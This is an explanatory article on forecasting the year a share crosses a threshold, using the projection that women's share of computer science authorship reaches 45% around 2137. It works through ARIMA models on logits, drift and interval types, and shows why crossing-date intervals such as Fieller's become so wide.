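# Forecasting when a share will reach a threshold by extending its trend, and why the dates are so uncertain

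## What it means to forecast a crossing date

Wang, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) projected in *Gender Trends in Computer Science Authorship* that women's share of computer science authorship would reach 45% around 2137. They calculated women's share for each year from 1970 to 2018, fitted a time-series model to those figures, and extended the curve until it reached 45%.

A crossing-date forecast estimates when a quantity will first reach a level chosen in advance. Researchers make such forecasts for the loss of Arctic sea ice and the extinction of animal populations. The result is a calendar year, which is easy to understand and repeat, but a single year doesn't show the choices behind the forecast or how uncertain it is.

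### The share and the threshold

A share is a proportion between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%, for which there is a new figure at regular intervals. In the authorship case the figure for each year is

share of women = author entries by women ÷ all author entries

where an author entry is one person's name on one paper. A paper with three authors adds three entries, and someone who publishes ten papers in a year counts ten times. Wang and colleagues inferred gender from first names and divided the ambiguous ones, so that an author called Taylor counts as 0.55 of a woman and 0.45 of a man. Millions of papers lie behind the result, but the series that goes into the forecasting model is short: one number a year, 49 numbers in all.

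The threshold is the level whose crossing the forecaster wants to date. Wang and colleagues counted any share between 45% and 55% as parity between women and men, rather than only 50%. The threshold for such a range, called a parity band, is its nearer edge, here 45%.

They needed a band because they expected growth in women's share to slow and level off at 50%, and a curve of that kind gets closer to 50% every year but never reaches it. For example, a share that starts at 40% and closes half of the remaining gap every 20 years reaches 45% after 20 years, 49% after about 66 years and 49.9% after about 133 years. The date therefore depends partly on the width of the band. A forecaster who set the lower edge of the band at 48% instead of 45% would publish a later year from the same data and curve.

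Forecasters in other fields also estimate crossing dates. Diebold and Rudebusch (2019), in *Probability Assessments of an Ice-Free Arctic*, estimated when the Arctic Ocean would be "effectively ice-free", which allows for some remaining ice.

### Fixing the level and asking for the year

A crossing forecast estimates when a share will reach a chosen level, such as the year women's share will reach 45%. Most forecasts instead estimate the level at a chosen date, such as women's share in 2050. On a graph with years along the bottom and the share up the side, one finds the crossing date by going across from 45% to the curve and reading the year below, rather than by going up from 2050 to the curve.

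With a single smooth curve, the two readings are equally simple, but a difference appears once the forecast includes uncertainty. Standard software prints a range for each future year, and Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warned against reading too much into a series of these ranges. Each may have a 95% chance of containing its own year's value, yet the chance that at least one value falls outside its range is much greater than 5%. A first crossing likewise depends on the values in all the years up to the date in question.

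Suppose that a share cannot reach the threshold before 2050, and that a forecast gives it an even chance of being above the threshold in 2050 and an even chance in 2051. The chance of a crossing by 2051 is 50% if the share is always above the threshold in both years or in neither, but 75% if the two years are independent, even though the forecast for each year is the same. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025), a survey of machine-learning systems for forecasting, proves the general result that separate forecasts for each date cannot determine the probability of an event that depends on the whole path, unless the forecaster adds an assumption about how the values on different dates are related.

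The forecaster uses the model to simulate thousands of possible paths for the share and records the first year in which each path reaches the threshold. The fraction of paths that first cross in a given year estimates how likely that crossing date is under the model. The forecaster records the first year because a share that moves up and down can reach a 45% threshold one year and fall back to 44% the next.

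A common shortcut is to average the paths and see when the average crosses the threshold. *On a new approach for estimating threshold crossing times* (de la Peña, 2011) compared this method with estimates based on each path's own crossing time, using projections of declining rainfall in the American Southwest and the Mediterranean, and found the path-by-path estimates better in several situations. The two methods can give very different dates. Suppose three paths start at 40% and gain 1, 0.5 and 0.1 percentage points a year. They reach 45% after 5, 10 and 50 years, an average of about 22 years, but the average path reaches 45% in a little over 9. If the slowest path were flat, it would never cross, so the three crossing times would have no average, but the average path would still cross after 10 years.

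A forecast of a crossing date is most informative when it assigns probabilities across the possible years. Diebold and Rudebusch, for example, estimate an almost 60% chance that the Arctic Ocean will become effectively ice-free sometime in the 2030s.

### Trend, random walk and drift

The trend is the long-run direction of a series, apart from its yearly ups and downs. Women's share of computer science authors has trended upward, from around 17% in the 1970s to 27% in the last year of the data, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

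Such a rise is commonly pictured in two ways. In the first, the share follows a fixed line and each year's figure falls a little above or below it, so an unusually high year has no lasting effect. In the second, called a random walk, each year's share is the previous year's plus a step of partly random size. A large step up has a lasting effect because the next step starts from the higher level.

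Drift is the average step of a random walk. A walk with no drift is as likely to go down as up, and one with positive drift tends to rise. The textbook chapter *Some simple forecasting methods* estimates drift as the average change in the historical data. Women's share of authorship rose ten points over four decades or more, which is somewhat less than a quarter of a point a year. At that pace, the share would rise the remaining 18 points to 45% around the end of this century. The 2137 date is later because it comes from a curve that flattens as it approaches 50%.

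Drift is hard to measure and hard to judge by eye. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models*, a set of teaching notes, points out that simulated random walks often show convincing trends, and that the same settings will usually produce a rise in one run and a fall in another. The notes also analyze the dollar-euro exchange rate from January 1999 to December 2014. The average daily change over those 4,006 observations was only about a tenth of its standard error (the typical error in such an estimate), so the data could not show whether the rate had any drift.

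Women's share of authorship has risen far more steadily than an exchange rate moves, so its drift is easier to estimate. But an estimate from 49 yearly figures can still be wrong, and the further away the threshold is, the more that error shifts the date. With 18 points to go at a quarter of a point a year, an error of a twentieth of a point in the yearly drift moves the date by more than a decade.

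Random steps add further uncertainty, even when the forecaster knows the drift exactly. Their effects accumulate over time, and in a random walk the typical forecast error doubles when the horizon is four times as long.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Error in the estimated drift and randomness in future steps call for different kinds of interval. A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true drift. A prediction interval is meant to contain a future observation, such as next year's share, with a stated probability. Chatfield makes this distinction because a future value is still random at the time of the forecast, whereas the true drift is already fixed.

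If the drift stays constant, enough years of data would shrink its confidence interval almost to nothing. The prediction interval for next year's share would not shrink that far, because next year's step would still be random.

A crossing date can have a confidence interval or a prediction interval, depending on how the date is defined. The year in which the underlying trend reaches 45% depends on fixed quantities such as the drift, so a confidence interval is appropriate. If the date is instead the year in which the measured share first reaches 45%, it is a future event and requires a prediction interval. This will generally be wider because it allows for the random steps as well as the error in the drift. Someone planning around the actual event needs the prediction interval.

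Readers can't rely on published labels to tell which kind of interval they are looking at. Wang and colleagues call the ranges around their projections "confidence intervals" in their captions and "predictive" intervals in their description of the method. Chatfield notes that some standard works on forecasting also use "confidence interval" for a range around a future value.

Confusing the precision of an estimate with the spread of individual outcomes can lead people to misjudge an effect. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw the same findings in charts that showed the precision of the estimate, the spread of individual outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the precision of the estimate could substantially overestimate a treatment's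 effect, despite their training.

### Sampling error and process noise

Two sources of yearly variation are also easy to confuse. Suppose a researcher draws a million authors at random from everyone who published in a large field this year, and 27% of them are women. The sampling error, which arises because the researcher counted only some of the cases, is less than a tenth of a percentage point in either direction. It would be about three hundredths of a point with ten million authors, and zero with a complete count of the field.

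None of this helps much in predicting next year's share. The share may rise or fall by half a percentage point because universities admitted a different mix of doctoral students, or because a subfield with few women grew quickly. This real variation around the trend is called process noise. A larger sample measures it more precisely after it has happened but doesn't reduce it.

Ecologists make the same distinction when they forecast extinctions, which are crossings of a threshold at or near zero. *Population assessment using multivariate time‐series analysis*, a study of rockfish in Puget Sound, separates "process variance", the real fluctuations in abundance, from "observation variance", the errors in observing it. According to the study, this separation is essential for unbiased forecasts of extinction but can be difficult with only one series. A forecaster of a single share usually has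 only one.

The 2019 preprint seems to confuse sampling error with process noise. For comparison with computer science, Wang and colleagues projected women's share of authorship in Medline, a database of biomedical literature, and obtained 45% around 2048, with an interval of only 2045 to 2051. They attributed the narrow interval to the large number of authors. But the model used only the yearly shares since 2002, at most seventeen numbers, and not the number of authors behind each share. A large number of authors removes sampling error from the shares but not process noise. The interval is narrow mainly because the share changed by similar amounts each year over that short period, and the projection assumes that change will remain as steady for three more decades.

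A large count does not correct classification errors either. Medline did not require full author names until 2002, and the apparent share of women dropped that year. Wang and colleagues concluded that the earlier figures had been falsely high and left them out of the projection.

### Projection and forecast

A projection is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen. Demographers have long had to explain the difference. *Population projections*, a definition of the term from the French policy institute IPP, describes a projection as a statement of the form "if such trends continue, then such a population will result". The UK's national statistics office, the ONS, says that its population projections "are not forecasts" and will inevitably differ to some extent from the actual future population.

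By this standard the 2137 date is a projection. The preprint's abstract attaches the condition "if current trends continue" to its main result, but that condition is incomplete. If the yearly gains since the 1970s continued in a straight line, the share would reach 45% decades before 2137. The 2137 date depends on the share following a particular kind of curve towards a particular long-run level.

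Reports of a forecast crossing date tend to drop the condition that the trend continues. Lipton's blog post *Computer Science Gender Gap* (2019) quotes a New York Times headline, "The Gender Gap in Computer Science Research Won't Close for 100 Years", followed by an opening sentence that includes "if current trends hold". The post then says that the researchers "predict that parity will not be reached until 2167", which omits the condition and gives the wrong year. Gizmodo's headline, *Computer Science's Gender Gap Will Take More Than A Century To Fix*, also omits the condition. Axios' *Another century of gender inequality in computer science* includes it in one sentence but soon afterwards calls 2137 the "red-letter year". GeekWire calls 2137 the most likely scenario, but the calculation cannot support that claim about probability without evidence that the trend will continue.

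Part of the explanation is that people who shorten a sentence tend to cut the "if" clause first. Researchers also contribute when they use "projected", "predicted" and "forecast" interchangeably, as the preprint does. The interval around the date probably makes matters worse. It covers only the variation that the model includes, but a range of several decades looks as if it allows for anything that might happen. However wide the interval is, it doesn't account for changes to the process that generated the data, such as a new admissions policy or a collapse in the number of students choosing the subject.

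A projection can therefore be free of error and still miss by a century. Using it as a forecast requires the further claim that the process behind the share will continue as before, and that claim needs separate evidence. Lucy Lu Wang, the preprint's lead author, told GeekWire that the trend line was not fixed and that a modest increase in the rate of change would make a dramatic difference. In a later version of the paper, Wang and colleagues state that their forecasts do not account for interventions not yet in effect.

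## Fitting an ARIMA model to a share and projecting it

Wang and colleagues made their projection with an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model, a standard forecasting tool that describes a series using its own past values and past random shocks. To apply one to a share, a forecaster converts the yearly figures to a scale without upper or lower limits, chooses and fits a model on that scale, projects it forward, and converts the result back to a share.

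Suppose, for example, that a share rose from 15.5% to 25% over 40 years, which gives 41 yearly figures and 40 year-to-year changes.

### From shares to logits

The forecaster should calculate every yearly figure the same way and leave out an incomplete final year, because the forecast starts from the last figure and any error in it carries forward.

Fitting a model directly to the share can produce impossible forecasts. A share that gains a fixed amount every year eventually passes 100%, and the lower end of a wide interval can fall below zero. The logit transformation prevents both. For a share F,

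logit(F) = ln(F / (1 − F))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds. A share of 25% has odds of one to three and a logit of about −1.10, a share of 50% has a logit of 0, and a share of 75% has a logit of about +1.10. Any real number converts back to a share between 0 and 1. Only shares of exactly 0% and 100% have no logit, which can be a problem when yearly counts are small.

In the invented series, the logit rises by an average of 0.015 a year, and the yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.03. A rise of 0.015 adds about 0.28 percentage points to a share of 25%, 0.38 points to a share of 50%, and 0.14 points to a share of 90%. A straight line in the logit is therefore an S-shaped curve in the share, steepest at 50% and flatter towards either end.

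Some shares may level off well below 100%. The scaled logit allows for this by including a ceiling, a:

y = ln(F / (a − F)), which converts back as F = a / (1 + e^(−y))

Forecasts then stay between 0 and a. The forecaster can also set a lower limit above zero. For example, *Forecasting within limits* (2014), a blog post on the method, keeps forecasts of the price of a dozen eggs between 50 and 400 cents.

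The ceiling must be higher than every share in the data, but the data may otherwise do little to narrow it down. For example, two smooth curves can both run from 15.5% to 25% over the 40 years of the invented series, one with a ceiling of 100% and the other with a ceiling of 50%. They are never much more than a quarter of a percentage point apart in that time, which is less than the typical random change in a single year. Ten years into the future they are still close, at 27.9% and 27.5%. Forty years into the future they are at 37.8% and 34.5%, and the gap continues to widen. The examples below use the ordinary logit, with a ceiling of 100%.

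### The ARIMA equation

Let y_t be the logit in year t, and let B be the backshift operator, which replaces a value with the previous year's value, so that B y_t = y_(t−1). An ARIMA(p,d,q) model is

(1 − φ_1 B − … − φ_p B^p) (1 − B)^d y_t = c + (1 + θ_1 B + … + θ_q B^q) ε_t

where ε_t is the random shock in year t. The shocks have an average of zero and the same variance every year, and each is independent of the others. The forecaster chooses the whole numbers p, d and q, known as the orders of the model, and then estimates the constant c, the coefficients φ and θ, and the variance of the shocks from the data.

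The number d is how many times the forecaster differences the series, which means replacing each value with its change from the year before. With d = 0 the model describes the logits themselves, with d = 1 their yearly changes, and with d = 2 the changes in those changes. If d = 1 and p and q are both zero, the model is the random walk from the previous section.

The number p is how many past values of the differenced series the model uses to predict the next one. Suppose d = 1, p = 1 and φ_1 = 0.4. If the logit rises by 0.05 more than usual this year, the model predicts that it will rise by 0.02 more than usual next year and 0.008 more than usual the year after.

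The number q counts the past shocks that enter the equation directly. With d = 1, q = 1 and θ_1 = −0.8, a shock moves the logit by its full size in the year it occurs, but four fifths of the effect disappears the following year and the rest is permanent. This pattern suits a share with a lot of measurement error, where an unusually high figure tends to be followed by a fall.

The effect of the constant depends on d. R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R*, a post about the statistical software R, sets out where the forecasts go in the long run:

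| Differencing | Without a constant | With a constant |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | to zero | to the average of the past data |
| d = 1 | to a level near the last few values | along a straight line whose slope is the average past change |
| d = 2 | along a straight line whose slope depends on the last few values | along a quadratic curve |

The central forecast for a rising share keeps rising indefinitely only if the model has d = 1 and a constant, or d = 2. Under the other models, it levels off or returns to the share's past average, and may never reach the threshold. Adding a constant when d = 2 would produce a quadratic trend, which the post calls "particularly dangerous when forecasting", and the R functions it describes do not allow this.

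When d = 1 and p = 0, the constant is the drift. When p is above zero, the constant is the drift multiplied by 1 − φ_1 − … − φ_p, so a constant of 0.009 and a φ_1 of 0.4 give a drift of 0.015. R reports the drift rather than the constant.

The equation in Wang and colleagues' paper has 1 − B^d instead of (1 − B)^d. The two are identical when d = 1. When d = 2, the paper's version would subtract the value from two years earlier, which is not the same as differencing twice. This appears to be a slip in the printed equation, since the software they used differences the series correctly.

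### How software chooses the model

Forecasters long considered choosing the orders of an ARIMA model subjective and difficult. Hyndman and Khandakar's *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* describes an algorithm in their forecast package for R that chooses them automatically. Wang and colleagues used the package's auto.arima function.

The function chooses d first, using repeated unit-root tests. A series has a unit root if shocks permanently change its level, as in a random walk. The default is the KPSS test, which assumes that the series varies around a constant level and rejects that assumption only if the data strongly contradict it. After each rejection, the function differences the series and tests again, until the test no longer rejects the assumption or d reaches 2.

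Next, the function chooses p and q and decides whether to include a constant. It compares models by an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The default criterion is the AICc:

AICc = −2 ln(L) + 2k + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

Here L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the estimated model. The number of estimated parameters, including the variance of the shocks, is k, and n is the number of values left after differencing. The forecaster chooses the model with the lowest AICc, but can't use the AICc to choose d, because differencing changes the data and likelihoods for different data are not comparable.

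By default, the R function described in R Documentation's *auto.arima* page allows p and q to be as high as 5, which makes 36 combinations, each with or without a constant. The textbook chapter *ARIMA modelling in R* explains that the function tries only some of them. It starts with a few simple models, moves to a similar model whenever that lowers the AICc, and stops when no neighboring model is better. This saves time for a business forecasting thousands of products, but it can miss the best model. A note in the package's source code, *R/newarima2.R*, recommends turning the shortcut off for anyone who is analyzing a single series and has time to wait. The full search is quick with 50 yearly figures.

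### What a short series cannot settle

A yearly share usually has between 20 and 50 figures, and automatic selection leaves several important questions open with so few.

One question is whether the share follows a fixed line or a random walk with drift. The default KPSS test can't distinguish the two, because it checks for a constant level. A share that varies around a steadily rising line fails the test, and the function differences it just as it would a random walk. A forecaster can instead run a version of the test that starts by assuming a fixed line. The Dickey-Fuller test, a common alternative, starts from the opposite assumption, that the series has a unit root. A short series often contains too little evidence to reject either assumption, and the answer then depends on which test the forecaster picked.

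Another question is whether successive changes are correlated. With 40 changes, adding a term for this improves the AICc only if the sample correlation is stronger than about 0.24, in either direction. The sampling error is typically about 0.15, so the function will often leave the term out even when the true correlation is 0.3. The long-range intervals are then about a quarter too narrow, because above-average rises tend to follow each other and their effects build up.

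The same lack of data can determine whether the forecast rises at all. With 40 changes, the AICc favors including a drift only if the estimated drift is at least about 1.5 times its standard error. In the invented series it is about three times, so the function would include it. If the yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.065 instead of 0.03, the function would select a random walk without drift and forecast 25% for every future year, even though the share would still have risen from 15.5% to 25%.

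The textbook chapter *Forecasting very short time series* describes the AICc as a proxy for the error in forecasts one period ahead, but a crossing forecast depends on the error many periods ahead. A model can be the best available for next year and still be poor for the next half century. The usual remedy is to hold back some of the data and test the model on them, but the chapter notes that short series leave too few observations for this. It also notes that choosing by AICc tends to give very simple models for short series, because the error in estimating more than one or two parameters would spoil the forecasts. So when the function returns a random walk with drift, the data may simply have been too few to support anything more complicated.

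### Estimating the model and checking the residuals

Software estimates most ARIMA models by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. For a random walk with drift, the estimate in the R manual page Hyndman's *forecast.rw model* is simply the average past change, which is easy to work out by hand. When the forecaster adds up the changes, every logit except the first and the last cancels out, which leaves

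estimated drift = (last logit − first logit) / n = (−1.10 + 1.70) / 40 = 0.015

where n is the number of past changes. The 39 figures in between have no effect on the estimate. They affect only s, the standard deviation of the changes.

This makes the choice of starting year more important than it looks. If the first figure in the invented series had been 17% instead of 15.5%, and the later figures had stayed the same, the estimated drift would have been about 0.012, a fifth lower. The earliest years often have the fewest observations and the poorest records.

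The forecaster then checks the residuals, which are the differences between each year's actual value and the model's forecast of it from the year before. They should average about zero, vary by a similar amount throughout the period, and show no correlation from one year to the next. Wang and colleagues report that a Shapiro-Wilk test found no significant departure from a normal distribution. The standard formula for intervals assumes normality, but correlation between residuals has more effect on how quickly the intervals should widen, and a normality test does not detect it.

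### How differencing determines the width of the interval

The choice of d has a modest effect on next year's forecast and a very large one on forecasts for later decades. SMU's teaching notes, *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, derive this for the two simplest cases, in which the forecaster knows the slope exactly and the shocks have variance σ².

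If the logit varies around a fixed line independently from year to year, the error in a forecast h years ahead is that year's distance from the line. Its variance is σ², whether h is 1 or 100. If the distances are correlated from year to year, the variance grows with h at first but soon levels off.

In a random walk with drift, the shocks are permanent, so the forecast error after h years is the sum of all the shocks since the forecast,

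ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_h

and because the shocks are independent, their variances add up to hσ². The width of the interval grows with the square root of h.

With d = 2, the drift changes over time. A shock this year raises the level and also makes the series rise faster in every later year. The variance of the forecast error eventually grows with the cube of h, so the interval widens faster than the forecast moves along its trend.

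The table applies each model to the invented series, with σ = 0.03 and a slope of 0.015 at the time of the forecast. In the d = 2 model, a tenth of each shock carries over into the drift. Every row has the same central forecast, 27.9% after ten years and 37.8% after 40.

| Model for the logit | Growth of the interval | 95% interval after 10 years | 95% interval after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line with independent errors | none | 26.7% to 29.1% | 36.4% to 39.2% |
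| d = 1 with drift | with the square root of h | 24.3% to 31.8% | 29.5% to 46.8% |
| d = 2 | eventually with h to the power 1.5 | 22.7% to 33.8% | 15.8% to 66.4% |

After 40 years, the interval is about three percentage points wide under the first model and about fifty under the last. Yet a short series may not be enough to tell the two models apart. If only a tenth of each shock carries over into the drift, the yearly variation can easily hide the change in drift over 40 years, and the KPSS test may well select d = 1.

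Some models also fall between the first two rows. With d = 1, q = 1 and θ_1 = −0.8, only a fifth of each shock is permanent, and the variance after ten years is 1.36σ², compared with 10σ² for a random walk. The variance still grows without limit, but much more slowly.

The SMU notes report that most economists consider the fixed-line intervals too optimistic, because actual outcomes fall outside them far more than 5% of the time, especially at long horizons. Women's share of authorship may be steadier than the economic data behind that judgment, because most of the people who publish in one year also publish in the next. But a fixed line implies that the share will return to it after every departure, even one caused by a lasting change in who enters the field. Unless the forecaster can say what would pull the share back, d = 1 is the safer choice.

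### Allowing for error in the drift

So far we have assumed that the drift is known exactly. In practice the forecaster has to estimate it, and the interval should allow for the error in that estimate.

Let y be the current logit, c the true drift and ĉ the estimated drift. The logit h years from now will be y + hc + ε_1 + … + ε_h, and the forecast is y + hĉ. The forecast error is the difference between them:

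h(c − ĉ) + ε_1 + … + ε_h

The estimate ĉ is an average of n past changes, so its variance is σ²/n. Multiplying the error in the drift by h multiplies its variance by h², which gives h²σ²/n. The future shocks contribute hσ², as before. Since the error in ĉ depends only on past shocks, it is independent of the future ones, and the two variances add. Replacing the unknown σ² with its estimate s² gives

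forecast variance = s²(h + h²/n)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the drift. They are equal when h = n, so that the forecast extends as far ahead as the data extend back. Beyond that point, the error in the drift is the larger source of uncertainty.

For the invented series ten years ahead, the calculation on the logit scale is:

- central forecast: −1.099 + 10 × 0.015 = −0.949
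- variance: 0.03² × (10 + 10²/40) = 0.0009 × 12.5 = 0.01125
- standard deviation: √0.01125 = 0.106
- 95% interval: −0.949 ± 1.96 × 0.106, or −1.157 to −0.741

Converted back to shares, the forecast is about 28%, a gain of about three percentage points over the decade from today's 25%. The 95% interval is about eight points wide, from about 24% to 32%, so it includes a small fall.

Some software omits the second term. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) explains that the random walk with drift is one of the few ARIMA models for which a simple formula can account for error in the estimated parameters. In the forecast package, the rwf function, which fits only random walks, uses that formula. The Arima function can fit the same model but ignores error in the estimated drift. R Documentation's *predict.Arima*, the manual page for a related function, notes the omission and cites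 a textbook for the view that "the effect is small".

For the invented series, ignoring the drift error is reasonable at ten years, when including it widens the interval on the logit scale by only 12%. At 40 years, including it widens the interval by 41%, from 29.5–46.8% to 26.4–50.7%, and at 100 years it almost doubles the width. The default ARIMA interval is therefore unreliable for a yearly share extended many decades. Even the corrected formula leaves out uncertainty about the choice of model, which freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists as another source of error.

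### Converting the forecast back to a share

To turn a logit y back into a share, the forecaster calculates 1/(1 + e^(−y)), or a/(1 + e^(−y)) if the share has a ceiling a. The same formula converts the center and the ends of the interval. A higher logit always means a higher share, so if 95% of possible logits lie between two values, 95% of possible shares lie between the corresponding shares. *Forecasting within limits* makes this point about any transformation that preserves order.

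The interval is no longer symmetric, however. In the ten-year forecast, it extends 4.0 percentage points below the center and 4.4 points above it, because a given change in the logit moves the share more when the share is closer to 50%. This asymmetry grows as the interval widens.

On the logit scale, the central forecast is both the mean and the median, because the normal distribution is symmetric. After conversion to a share, it is still the median but generally not the mean. For example, if the logit is equally likely to be −2 or 0, its mean is −1, which corresponds to a share of 26.9%. But the two possible shares are 11.9% and 50%, and their mean is 31.0%.

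The documentation from tidyverts, a group of R packages for time series, gives an approximate correction: add half the forecast variance times the second derivative of the function that converts logits back to shares. For the ordinary logit, with F as the median share and v as the forecast variance on the logit scale, this becomes

mean ≈ F + ½ v F(1 − F)(1 − 2F)

The mean lies between the median and 50%. In the invented series the difference between them is tiny, about 0.05 percentage points after ten years and 0.2 points after 40, but it means that two programs can draw slightly different central lines from the same model. The fable package reports the mean by default, whereas a forecaster who converts the logits by hand gets the median. The median is easier to relate to a threshold, because in the year when it reaches 45%, the share has an even chance of being above 45% under the model.

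## Why the interval on a date is so wide

For the invented series in the previous section, the 95% interval for the share ten years from now is about eight percentage points wide. With the same model and data, the 95% interval for the time until the share reaches 45% is about 31 to 188 years. The second interval is so wide because finding a date means dividing by the slope, which is small and uncertain.

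### Dividing the gap by the slope

On a straight line, the time until a share reaches its threshold is

waiting time = gap / slope

where the gap is the distance from today's level to the threshold and the slope is the rise per year. The invented series follows a straight line on the logit scale, so both quantities are in logits. A share of 25% has a logit of −1.099 and a share of 45% has a logit of −0.201, which makes the gap 0.898. At 0.015 a year, the waiting time is 0.898 / 0.015, or about 60 years.

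The slope is estimated from 40 past changes, so its standard error is 0.03/√40 = 0.0047 and its 95% confidence interval is 0.015 ± 0.0093, or 0.0057 to 0.0243. Dividing the gap to the threshold by each end of this interval gives 37 years for the steepest slope and 157 years for the shallowest.

The interval on the slope is symmetric, but the interval on the date extends from 23 years before the central date to 97 years after it. Adding 0.0093 to the slope makes it 1.6 times as steep, which shortens the wait to about 60% as long. Subtracting 0.0093 makes the slope only 38% as steep, which makes the wait 2.6 times as long. The wait can't fall below zero however steep the slope is, but it can reach thousands of years if the slope is close enough to zero.

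This range is a confidence interval for the date the underlying trend reaches 45%, so it covers only the error in the slope.

### A quick rule and where it fails

A simple rule, known as the delta method, converts an error in the forecast level into an error in the date:

error in date ≈ error in level / slope

If a forecast of the share is one percentage point too low, the forecast date is half a year too late when the share is rising by two points a year, but ten years too late when it is rising by a tenth of a point a year.

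By the variance formula in the previous section, the forecast for the invented series 60 years ahead has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √(60 + 60²/40) = 0.367 on the logit scale. Dividing by the slope of 0.015 converts this to about 24 years, so the 95% interval is 60 ± 48 years, or 12 to 108.

Both ends of the interval are much too early. Under the model, the chance that the share reaches 45% within 12 years is less than one in a hundred million, not the 2.5% that the interval implies. The rule is wrong because it applies the uncertainty at year 60 to every year. The standard deviation is only a third as large at year 12 and 1.6 times as large at year 108. If the yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.03, the rule would give 60 ± 80 years, which begins 20 years in the past.

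The rule works well when the slope is precise. When the slope's standard deviation is 0.005, it gives 52 to 68 years, and the more exact calculation described below gives 53 to 69. In *Ratios*, a guide to confidence limits, Franz (2007) treats the delta method as a serious option when the error in the denominator is small compared with the denominator. Simulations in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) confirm that delta-method intervals can miss their stated confidence level when the denominator is close to zero.

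Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that a population will fall to a threshold by a given year. Hakoyama (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk*, simulated 10,000 sets of estimates for each of 2,688 combinations of drift, variability, distance to the threshold, horizon and length of record. A 95% interval should miss the true probability 5% of the time. Delta-method intervals missed it 8.5% of the time on average, with rates from nearly 0% to 100% across the combinations. Hakoyama's own method, derived from the exact distributions of the estimates, missed between 4.4% and 7.6% of the time. The simulated data came from the model that the intervals assume, so these results show only how well the methods work when that model is correct.

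### Fieller's interval

In 1940, the statistician Edgar Fieller published a better interval for a ratio. His method tests each possible value of the ratio against the data and keeps those that the test does not reject, rather than estimating how much the ratio varies.

If T is the true waiting time, the true gap minus T times the true slope is exactly zero. With an estimated gap ĝ and an estimated slope ĉ, the difference ĝ − Tĉ will not be exactly zero, but it should be small compared with its own standard error. The 95% interval contains every T for which

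(ĝ − Tĉ)² ≤ 1.96² (v_g − 2T v_gc + T² v_c)

where v_g and v_c are the variances of the two estimates and v_gc is their covariance. For the trend in the invented series, the gap is known and only v_c matters. The ends of the interval are then 37 and 157 years, the same as from dividing the gap by the ends of the interval on the slope.

The condition is a quadratic inequality in T. When all the terms are on one side, the coefficient of T² is ĉ² − 1.96² v_c, which is positive only if the slope is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The interval has two finite ends if this coefficient is positive and is unbounded otherwise.

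In the invented series, the slope is 3.2 standard errors above zero. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the slope would be only 1.9 standard errors above zero, and its confidence interval would run from −0.0005 to 0.0305. Fieller's interval would then contain every date more than 29 years in the future. It would also contain every date more than 1,800 years in the past, because a trend falling very slowly would have passed 45% on its way down. If the gap were also uncertain and might be zero, the interval could include every possible date. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* (2017) calls such an interval "of course useless".

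Any method that always returns a finite interval for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level, according to a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that Franz cites. The theorem covers the delta method and also the standard bootstrap, which recalculates the ratio on many random resamples of the data. It does not apply when the ratio is known in advance to stay within limits, for instance because the slope cannot be less than some positive amount. A forecaster would need evidence from outside the series to justify such a limit.

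Franz points out that if researchers report a ratio only when its interval is bounded, the confidence level of the reported intervals can be arbitrarily low. A crossing date with an interval of "29 years to never" makes a poor headline, so readers are more likely to see dates from series whose estimated slope happened to be steep.

Automatic model selection doesn't prevent this. The AICc favors including a drift when it is at least about 1.5 standard errors from zero (see the previous section). If the drift is between 1.5 and 1.96 standard errors above zero, the software draws a rising line with a definite crossing date, even though the 95% interval on that date has no upper end.

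### Reading across the band

A forecast of when the share itself will reach 45% must also allow for future random steps. A common method is to draw a horizontal line at the threshold and note where it meets the upper and lower edges of the prediction band. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017), a paper on studies of how patients respond to different drug doses, describes this method as simpler than dividing the width of the band by the slope. It also notes that the method can fail to give a finite interval, because an edge of the band may never meet the line.

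After h years, the edges of the band for the invented series have moved from today's logit by

0.015h ± 1.96 × 0.03 × √(h + h²/40)

The upper edge reaches the threshold when the plus sign gives 0.898, and the lower edge when the minus sign does. Squaring gives one quadratic equation for both dates:

(0.898 − 0.015h)² = 1.96² × 0.03² × (h + h²/40)

Its solutions are about 31 and 188 years, which are easy to check:

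- after 31 years, the upper edge has risen by 0.465 + 0.436 = 0.901
- after 188 years, the lower edge has risen by 2.820 − 1.925 = 0.895

Both are within rounding of the gap of 0.898.

The early end of the interval is 29 years before the center and the late end is 128 years after it. The upper edge of the forecast band climbs quickly because the trend and the widening of the band both raise it. The trend also raises the lower edge, but the widening lowers it. The lower edge therefore falls for the first five or six years and then starts to rise, eventually by about 0.0057 a year, which is little more than a third of the slope of the central forecast. When the lower edge reaches 45%, the central forecast is at 85% and the upper edge is above 97%.

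The late end is very sensitive to the yearly variation:

| Standard deviation of yearly changes | Upper edge reaches 45% | Center reaches 45% | Lower edge reaches 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 38 years | 60 years | 115 years |
| 0.03 | 31 years | 60 years | 188 years |
| 0.04 | 26 years | 60 years | 438 years |
| 0.048 | 23 years | 60 years | about 9,600 years |
| 0.05 | 22 years | 60 years | never |

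The central date is the same in every row. Between the last two rows, the standard deviation rises by only 0.002, but the late end changes from thousands of years to never. The change occurs at a standard deviation of about 0.0484, where the slope is 1.96 standard errors above zero. The same condition applies to Fieller's interval, because over very long horizons the error in the slope outweighs the random steps. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the lower edge eventually falls by 0.0005 a year, so it keeps moving away from the threshold.

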